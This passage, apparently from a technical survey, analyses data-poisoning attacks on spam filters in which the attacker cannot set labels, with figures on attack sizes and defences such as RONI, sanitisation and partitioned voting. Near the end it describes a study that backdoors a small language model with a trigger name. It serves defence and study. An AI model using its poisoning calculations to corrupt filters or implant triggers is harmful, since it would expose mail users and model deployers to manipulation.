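Neither study attacked a spam filter, and the method doesn't transfer directly. An attacker can change thousands of pixels in an image by amounts too small to see, but replacing even one word in a message can change what the reader sees. The Android version of StingRay is a closer comparison, because an app either requests a permission or doesn't, just as a message either contains a word or doesn't. But an app's user may never look at its list of features, whereas readers label a message largely by its words.

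The parts of a message that readers rarely see are therefore the most useful to the attacker. Nelson's decoys used the headers, and the spammer who put an invisible copy of a message before the visible one could have poisoned a filter the same way. A provider can prevent some of these attacks by training only on what the reader saw, but it would then lose evidence about the sender, which is often more useful than the text.

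Rearranging a few words no longer works if the filter judges the visible text by its meaning, because it may represent the warning about watches and the pitch for watches quite differently. The attacker could instead write a genuine article about watches in the style of the pitch, with similar links and prices, to match its content as well as its vocabulary. But the more the article resembles the pitch, the more readers will report it, and the calculation for SpamBayes suggests that a minority of reports can defeat the attack.

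Spammers have an advantage over the attackers in the image experiments, who could not change their target. A spammer writes both the decoys and the pitch, and can adjust either. Huang and colleagues point out that a poisoning attacker can coordinate what goes into the training data with what comes afterwards. The spammer can write a milder pitch, so that the decoys don't have to be almost indistinguishable from a crude one. This combines poisoning with evasion, and requires less of each than either would need alone.

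The Poison Frogs attacker also knew the network's weights, though not its training data. Shafahi and colleagues justify this by noting that developers often build on well-known networks that anyone can download. A company that adds its own last layer to a public language model and trains that layer on employees' mail would be similarly exposed. An outsider attacking Gmail must use a substitute model, and a poison that lies close to the target in the substitute's representation may not lie close to it in Google's. Google also trains on far more messages than the number of dog and fish pictures in the Poison Frogs experiment, so one poison may hardly move the decision boundary.

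### What it costs not to choose the label

An attacker who controls labels needs only one mislabelled copy of the target, and no knowledge of the network's weights, to poison a network that fits its training data closely. Shafahi and colleagues did not test this alongside their own attack, but comparing the two shows how much harder poisoning is with correct labels. If the defender retrains only the last layer, one correctly labelled example is still enough, but the attacker also needs the network's weights and a way to compute the poison. If the defender retrains every layer, the attacker needs about 50 such examples and still fails in roughly four cases out of ten.

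In SpamBayes, an attacker who cannot set labels may need no more messages than one who can. An attacker who sets labels would store the three-word pitch itself as ham about 140 times. One who depends on honest readers needs the same 140 messages if all the readers keep them, because the filter ignores word order and counts the three words the same way when other text surrounds them. This attacker must also write something harmless around the words, and risks readers reporting it. A spammer already knows every word of the pitch, whereas an attacker who wants to block a competitor's bid has to guess its words.

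Newsome and colleagues' analysis of the correlated outlier attack covers both kinds of attacker. With false labels, the attacker can add harmless samples to the malicious pool that contain all of the planted features and none of the worm's necessary ones. This makes the planted features look worse and the necessary ones less typical of worms. Suppose the attacker plants ten features, puts three in each real attack, and needs content that occurs in one in 10,000 harmless samples. Their formulas then give the following limits:

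| Share of the malicious pool that is mislabelled | How common each planted feature can be in harmless traffic |
|---|---|
| None | 8% |
| 10% | 10% |
| 50% | 19% |
| 90% | 35% |

The attack works with correct labels alone, but false labels let the attacker use more common features. Using these features leaves the attacker more room to guess wrong about the harmless traffic. It also puts more of that traffic at risk, so the defender has a stronger reason to let the attack through.

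Nelson's experiment is the only one of these that trained a filter on the same type of decoy under both labels. Decoys labelled as ham hid more than 80% of the attacker's spam when they made up 1% of the training set. Even larger numbers of decoys labelled as spam hid less than 15% of ordinary spam. The two percentages refer to different mail, so their ratio isn't an exact measure of how much the attack weakens without the ham label. Spam labels would also make the filter treat the headers that the attacker planned to use as evidence of spam, so the attacker's own campaign would do worse than before.

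Attackers who can't choose labels also do narrower damage. Nelson's decoys helped only spam with matching headers, and Shafahi and colleagues' poisons changed the classification of one picture. A spammer who controlled the labels could get many kinds of spam accepted by labelling them all as ham, but one who doesn't needs new decoys for each pitch that shares no features with the old ones, and readers have to keep those decoys too. This narrowness can help the attacker, because a provider that watches only overall accuracy may not notice that one campaign is getting through.

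## Defences against an attacker who cannot choose labels

If every reader labels honestly, an attacker can get good mail blocked only by sending messages that deserve a spam label, and can get spam accepted only by sending messages that readers are willing to keep. The provider still has to decide which of these messages the filter should learn from, and how much weight to give each one.

### Testing each message before learning from it

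Nelson and colleagues call their test for harmful training messages Reject On Negative Impact, or RONI. For each new message, the provider draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from mail it already has, half of it spam. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new one, then compares their mistakes on the 50 test messages. It does this for five random draws and discards the new message if it adds too many mistakes on average.

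The test used 105 attack messages, from seven versions of the dictionary attack, and 120 ordinary spam messages. Each attack message reduced the number of good messages the filter classified correctly by an average of at least 6.8, out of roughly 25 in the test set, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. Any cut-off between the two figures catches every attack message without a false alarm.

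The test is sensitive because the training set is so small. A dictionary message is one of only 11 spam messages, so each of its words appears in 9% of the spam, about as often as a word from one of the ten ham messages appears in the ham. But ordinary spam also does measurable harm with so few messages, so a weaker attack could stay below 4.4 and go undetected. An attacker could split the dictionary into a hundred messages of about 1,000 words, each of which would probably pass. RONI would still be useful because, like a limit on message length, it would force the attacker to send about a hundred times as many messages.

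RONI failed to distinguish focused attack messages from ordinary spam. A message full of a competitor's product names harms only the competitor's future bid, and the 50 test messages are unlikely to contain anything similar. Decoys meant to get spam accepted should escape detection for the same reason, because the spam they are meant to help hasn't arrived yet. A provider can partly fix this by adding examples of important mail to every test set. This would protect election invitations, which follow a template, but not a bid that nobody has seen.

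### Moving the thresholds

Nelson and colleagues' other defence accepts the poisoned scores and changes how the filter interprets them. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam as well as ham, so spam may still score higher than ham even if both are above the usual thresholds. The provider trains a filter on half of its labelled mail, scores the other half, and chooses new thresholds from the results. For a possible threshold t, it calculates

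g(t) = N_{S,<}(t) / [N_{S,<}(t) + N_{H,>}(t)]

Here N_{S,<}(t) is the number of spam messages scoring below t, and N_{H,>}(t) is the number of ham messages scoring above it. The lower threshold is the value of t where g is 0.05, and the upper threshold is the value where g is 0.95. For example, g is 0.95 if 190 spam messages score below t and 10 ham messages score above it. A looser version uses 0.10 and 0.90.

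In a preliminary test with 10,000 training messages, the filter never classified ham as spam, however strong the dictionary attack, and called only a moderate share of it "unsure". But it called almost all spam "unsure", even when the attack made up just 1% of the training set. This is probably because spam already scored close to 1, so its scores had little room to stay above those of the ham as the attack raised them. Users would still find most of their good mail in the inbox, but to find the rest they would have to search a folder containing nearly all the spam.

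New thresholds wouldn't help against a focused attack. Such an attack raises the score of one expected message and leaves other mail almost unchanged, so the thresholds would hardly move.

### Discarding messages that lie far from the others

Sanitisation, which removes suspicious examples before training, can also work without measuring harm. Represent each message as a list of numbers x, and let μ₊ and μ₋ be the averages, or centroids, of known spam and known ham. Wang and colleagues studied two rules for deciding whether to keep a message with label y:

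- The *centroid rule* keeps it if ‖x − μ_y‖ ≤ τ, so the message must lie close to the average for its label.
- The *slab rule* keeps it if |(μ₊ − μ₋)·(x − μ_y)| ≤ τ, so only its position along the line between the two averages matters.

A smaller τ makes either rule stricter. Wang and colleagues calculated the averages from clean data that the attacker could not tamper with. A mail provider could get such data from a panel that labels randomly selected messages.

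The experiments tested the rules on medical records of breast tumours, film reviews, handwritten digits and pictures of clothing. In one experiment, the attacker added between 80 and 200 examples after the clean ones, trying to reverse the classifier. The slab rule was the strongest defence tested, and could prevent this even when it was loose enough to keep 70–80% of the clean data. In another experiment, a tenth of the stream came from the attacker throughout. The error rate was usually lowest when the rule kept 70% or 90% of the clean examples, because stricter rules discarded too much useful data.

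The attacker in these tests could choose labels. A defence that stops such an attacker also stops one who can't, so the success of the slab rule carries over. However, the attacker's goal in the tests was to reverse the classifier, which honest labels can already rule out by the labelling-oracle theorem. The tests therefore provide little evidence about the attacks that remain possible.

In the earlier example with two features, ten correctly labelled messages put too much weight on the irrelevant x₂, moving the weights to (1.5, 2). If honest messages all have length 1 and are spread evenly over all directions, this raises the error rate to about 30%.

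A slab rule that keeps 70% of the honest mail requires x₁ to be at least 0.29 in a spam message, but sets no limit on x₂. Ten copies of the message (0.29, 0.957) give weights of about (1.59, 1.94) and an error rate of 28%. A centroid rule that also keeps 70% doesn't help here. The attacker can shorten the messages from length 1 to 0.82, which brings them close enough to the spam average to pass, and ten still reach the original target.

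Rare words behave much like x₂. If a supplier's name appears in 4 of 1,000 ham messages and in no spam, adding it to a message changes the slab score by only 0.004, so the slab rule can't detect the words that a focused attack relies on. The centroid rule catches dictionary messages because distance from the average grows with message length. If each word counts as 1 when present, a message of 90,000 words lies about 300 units from the average, compared with about 17 for one of 300 words.

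### Attacks designed to pass sanitisation

In *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018) attacked five such rules. Two were the centroid and slab rules. Of the others, one discards examples far from their nearest neighbours, one discards examples a trained model fits badly, and one discards examples outside the main patterns in the data. Each rule removed the most unusual 5% of each class, as measured on data that already contained the poison.

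The target was a support vector machine trained on 4,137 messages from the Enron spam collection. Adding about 124 poisoned messages, 3% of the training set's size, raised the error rate from 3% to 24%. The strongest attack still raised it to 19% when the attacker had seen the training data but not the test messages.

One technique was to concentrate the poison in a few places, because a nearest-neighbour rule does not flag a strange message if several near-copies surround it. Koh and colleagues also proved that, for this type of classifier and a common kind of fixed rule, an attacker needs only two distinct messages, one labelled spam and one labelled ham, each repeated as often as necessary.

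In all three attacks, the attacker chooses the labels. Two of them try different proportions of spam and ham labels and keep the most damaging mixture. The third looks for the most harmful message under each label and uses whichever label does more harm. Two of the attacks also train a model on clean data mixed with test messages whose labels are reversed, to decide what the filter should learn. No reader checks whether the labels fit the text.

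The rise to 24% is therefore a result for a stronger attacker than one limited to honest labels, and the experiment doesn't measure how much of the damage would remain if somebody had labelled the 124 messages correctly. It does show that sanitisation isn't a substitute for protecting the labels.

Sending near-copies works without label control. If readers reliably report an attacker's spam, the attacker can send a hundred versions of it, and a nearest-neighbour rule will not flag them as anomalous. Mail providers can already group near-identical messages into campaigns, so they could limit how many messages from each campaign enter training. The attacker would then have to spread the poison out, which would make it easier to detect. In Koh and colleagues' tests, a simpler attack that did not concentrate its poison could not raise the error above 11% against two of the rules.

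A provider can also clean suspicious examples instead of discarding them. *Diffusion Denoising as a Certified Defense against Clean-label Poisoning* (Hong, Carlini and Kurakin, 2024) used an image-generating model to remove small, deliberate changes from training data. This reduced the success rates of seven clean-label attacks to between 0% and 16%, with almost no loss of accuracy. The method's guarantee covers only changes below a fixed size, like those in the poisoned pictures of dogs and fish. A spammer who writes a whole message isn't making a small change to an honest one, so the method has nothing comparable to remove.

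### Voting among separately trained filters

A provider that can't recognise poison can still limit its effect. Levine and Feizi (2020), in *Deep Partition Aggregation*, train classifiers on separate parts of the data and have them vote, as Blum and colleagues do. A fixed formula, or hash, assigns each example to a part using only the example itself. An injected message therefore enters only one part and can change at most one vote, whatever its text or label.

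Suppose there are 250 parts, and 200 classifiers call a bid ham while 50 call it spam. Each vote that changes sides narrows the gap by two, so 75 injected messages can at most produce a tie. The bid is certain to stay classified as ham after 75 injections if ties count as ham, or after 74 if ties count as spam. Both numbers are lower than the 101 messages in a 1% dictionary attack on 10,000 messages.

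The guarantee assumes the worst case, in which every injected message reaches a different part and changes its vote. Identical messages have the same hash, so 101 exact copies of a dictionary would corrupt only one part. The attacker can avoid this by adding a different nonsense word to each copy. If the copies then fell into parts at random, they would reach about 83 of the 250 parts, including about 67 of the 200 that classified the bid as ham. The bid would narrowly get through. An attacker who knows the hash can choose the nonsense words so that each copy goes to a different part, so the provider should keep the hash secret.

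With more parts, the vote can tolerate more attack messages, but each classifier learns from less mail. Dividing 10,000 messages among 250 parts gives each about 20 spam and 20 ham messages, which is roughly what SpamBayes needs to classify most mail correctly. Tolerating 101 injected messages with the same 80% majority would take about 340 parts, each with fewer than 30 messages.

Rare words are affected most. If a supplier has sent ten invoices, its name appears in the training data of at most ten of the 250 classifiers. Ten attack messages can't turn the whole vote against the supplier, but its ten invoices can't add much to the vote in its favour either.

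The method works much better on some tasks than others. Levine and Feizi could guarantee the classification of at least half the test images against more than 500 inserted examples on handwritten digits, but against only nine on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs.

A more exact guarantee might need fewer parts. The calculation above assumes that a single message can change a classifier's vote, which is often too pessimistic. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (Mohgaonkar, Gosch and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many label changes each classifier can withstand and combines the results. On CIFAR-10, the median number of changes tolerated was up to 26.5% higher with ten parts than with 1,000.

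Their guarantee covers an attacker who changes labels but can't alter the examples, whereas a spammer facing honest readers controls the messages but not their labels. The principle could still apply to mail. Suppose ten classifiers vote eight to two that an emailed bid is ham, and we can prove that an attacker needs at least ten injected messages for each vote changed. Producing a tie requires changing three votes, so the bid is safe from up to 29 messages. To take advantage of honest labels, the proof would have to cover only messages that a careful reader would label the way the attack requires, and that set is hard to define precisely for text.

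### Guarantees that depend on honest labels

Honest labels allow a stronger guarantee for some learners. Johny (2026), in *When Does More Correct Data Hurt?*, calls a learner *insertion-stable* if adding correctly labelled examples never makes it misclassify a message it would otherwise have got right. An attacker whose messages are all labelled correctly therefore can't cause new mistakes in such a learner, no matter how many messages they add, even if they have seen the honest examples first.

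One such learner, called Closure, marks a message as spam only if every rule that fits the data does so. Suppose the true rule is that spam contains all the words in some unknown list. Closure then requires a message to contain every word that all known spam messages share, so it never blocks ham. Another correctly labelled spam message can only remove unnecessary words from Closure's list, and another ham message changes nothing, so injected messages cannot make the filter worse. For this kind of rule, the expected error is below (21d + 34)/n, where n is the number of honest examples and d is the VC dimension. With d = 10 and n = 10,000, the bound is 2.4%.

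This is essentially the Polygraph learner that the red herring attack defeated. The two results are compatible because Johny's guarantee applies only to new messages from the same source as the honest examples, not to later copies that a worm's author has altered. The guarantee can therefore protect good mail from an attacker who wants it blocked, but it can't stop a spammer who designs the next campaign around what the filter has learned. It also requires the true rule to be of the assumed kind, and the dictionary attack shows that SpamBayes isn't insertion-stable.

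Voting isn't generally insertion-stable either. Larsen and colleagues proved that correctly labelled additions can raise the error of any majority-voting learner from the optimal order of d/n to d log(n/d)/n. The attacker needs about 2n/t additions, where t is the size of the smallest set on which a voter trains. With n = 10,000 messages split into parts of 40, that is 500. Johny reports that Mehrotra has since answered the question Larsen and colleagues left open, by showing that no learner can avoid this loss for the hardest classes of rules with a VC dimension d of at least 2. For d = 10 and n = 10,000, the loss multiplies the error by about eight, ignoring constants.

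Learners that can answer "unsure" also rely on honest labels. Edelman and Goel designed one that doesn't need to know in advance what honest mail looks like. For linear rules with two features, the number of mistakes plus abstentions on honest mail grows roughly as T^(2/3), where T is the number of messages. For a million messages that is about 10,000, or 1%, ignoring constants and logarithms. The result gives no bound for real filters, which use thousands of features.

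### Limits on what enters training

Simple limits offer no proven guarantees, but some filters already use them. SpamAssassin's training program, *sa-learn*, skips messages larger than 500 KB by default, according to its manual. At eight letters and a space per word, the Aspell list used in the dictionary attack takes up about 890 KB, so SpamAssassin would not learn from a message containing the whole list. The attacker could send the list in two halves, but would then need about twice as many messages. Mason's suggested limit of 1,000 tokens would be much more effective.

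A cap on training messages from each sender works against short messages too. In the small filter described at the beginning, ten spam messages raised the score of a supplier's name from 0.1 to 0.70. If the filter learns from at most two messages per sender and all ten come from one address, the score rises only to 0.36, which is still evidence of ham. The attacker then needs five senders to raise it to 0.70. The cap should apply to authenticated domains, because anyone can invent new addresses. An attacker can still buy more domains or use hijacked accounts at many companies, so the cap makes the attack harder but doesn't prevent it.

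Rspamd, another open-source filter, normally does not learn a message as spam if its word scores already give the message a spam probability of at least 0.95, or as ham if they give it a spam probability of at most 0.05 (*lua_bayes_learn.lua*). This would stop a simple focused attack in which pill advertisements mention a supplier, because the filter already recognises the advertisements as spam and so does not learn the supplier's name from them.

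An attacker can get past this check with messages that readers recognise as spam but the filter doesn't. Suppose SpamBayes used the same rule after learning from 5,000 spam and 5,000 ham messages, and the attacker's text consisted of 20 words that had each appeared in 50 ham and 5 spam messages. The filter would learn from about 130 reported copies before their index reached 0.95 and the rule stopped it from learning more. By then, a genuine message with the same 20 words would have the same index and go to the spam folder.

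Rspamd can also balance the numbers of spam and ham messages it learns automatically, though this option is off by default. When it is on, the filter stops learning spam once it has learned about 11% more spam than ham. This limits how much the filter learns from a flood of the attacker's messages, but those messages count toward the limit, so they can prevent it from learning from other people's spam.

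A list of trusted senders protects good mail more directly. If the filter always accepts authenticated mail from a listed supplier, poisoning the words in the supplier's invoices has no effect on delivery. The SpamAssassin manual recommends such a list, which it calls "welcomelisting", to a client who asks how to change the word-score filter's verdict. Election officials could ask voters to add the voting system's address to their lists before the invitations go out.

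A list of trusted senders can't include a company that the recipient has never dealt with, such as a new bidder for a contract. It also lets spam through when an attacker hijacks a trusted supplier's account. A provider can limit this risk by exempting trusted senders only from the word scores and still checking their mail for malware and dangerous links.

### Diluting poison with clean data

Wang and colleagues' two extreme cases suggest that enough honest mail will eventually make the attack insignificant when each honest example contains most of what the filter needs to learn. Their experiments followed the same pattern. Clean data quickly undid the damage on the tumour records, which have nine features, but on the film reviews, the attacker could cause more errors than there were poisoned examples when defences were weak.

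For a rare word in SpamBayes, adding more training mail may not help. In the earlier example, the supplier's name scored 0.70 after appearing in four ham messages and ten attack messages. If the provider adds 9,000 spam and 9,000 ham messages that don't mention the supplier, the attack's share of the training set falls from 0.5% to 0.05%, but the score stays at 0.70 because the name's frequency falls by the same factor in spam and ham. Six more of the supplier's invoices stored as ham would lower the score to 0.5, but somebody would first have to find them in the spam folder.

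Clean data can make poison more effective. *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) trained a small language model on 5,000 lists of numbers written by a copy of the model instructed to answer in German. The lists contained no German, but every request for a list included the name Michael. Trained on these lists alone, the model never answered ordinary questions in German. The researchers then added 100,000 similar lists from a model without the instruction, using requests that included other names or no name. With this larger training set, the trained model answered in German 72% of the time when the question mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

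They found the same effect in a classifier of handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and falsely labelled them 7. The classifier then misclassified 9.8% of other patched digits as 7. When they added 9,000 correctly labelled images of 0 to 4 without the patch, the rate rose to 60.5%.

Clarke and colleagues suggest that the clean data provide a contrast. If every example has both the patch and the false label, the classifier can't tell whether the label depends on the patch or on the digit underneath. Correctly labelled digits without the patch show that the false label depends on the patch. The effect therefore depends on a trigger, a feature that appears in the poison but not in the clean data. In the experiment with German, the effect also required a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it disappeared when the researchers removed the trigger. Adding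 unrelated data weakened it.

The digit experiment used false labels, but correct labels could produce the same contrast in mail. Suppose an attacker sends fake invoices in a supplier's name, and readers correctly report them. A linear filter has one feature for the layout of an invoice and another for the supplier's name. It learns to give spam a score of 1 and ham a score of −1. The smallest weights that fit the fake invoices alone are 0.5 for each feature. Adding genuine invoices from other companies, stored as ham, changes the weights to −1 for the layout and 2 for the name. A letter from the supplier that contains the name but isn't an invoice now scores 2 instead of 0.5.

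None of these studies tested such an attack on a spam filter, and SpamBayes would not behave this way because it scores each word separately. For filters that adjust their weights together, though, a provider should test suspicious messages alongside genuine mail of the same kind, such as invoices, because RONI's 20 random training messages might not include any.
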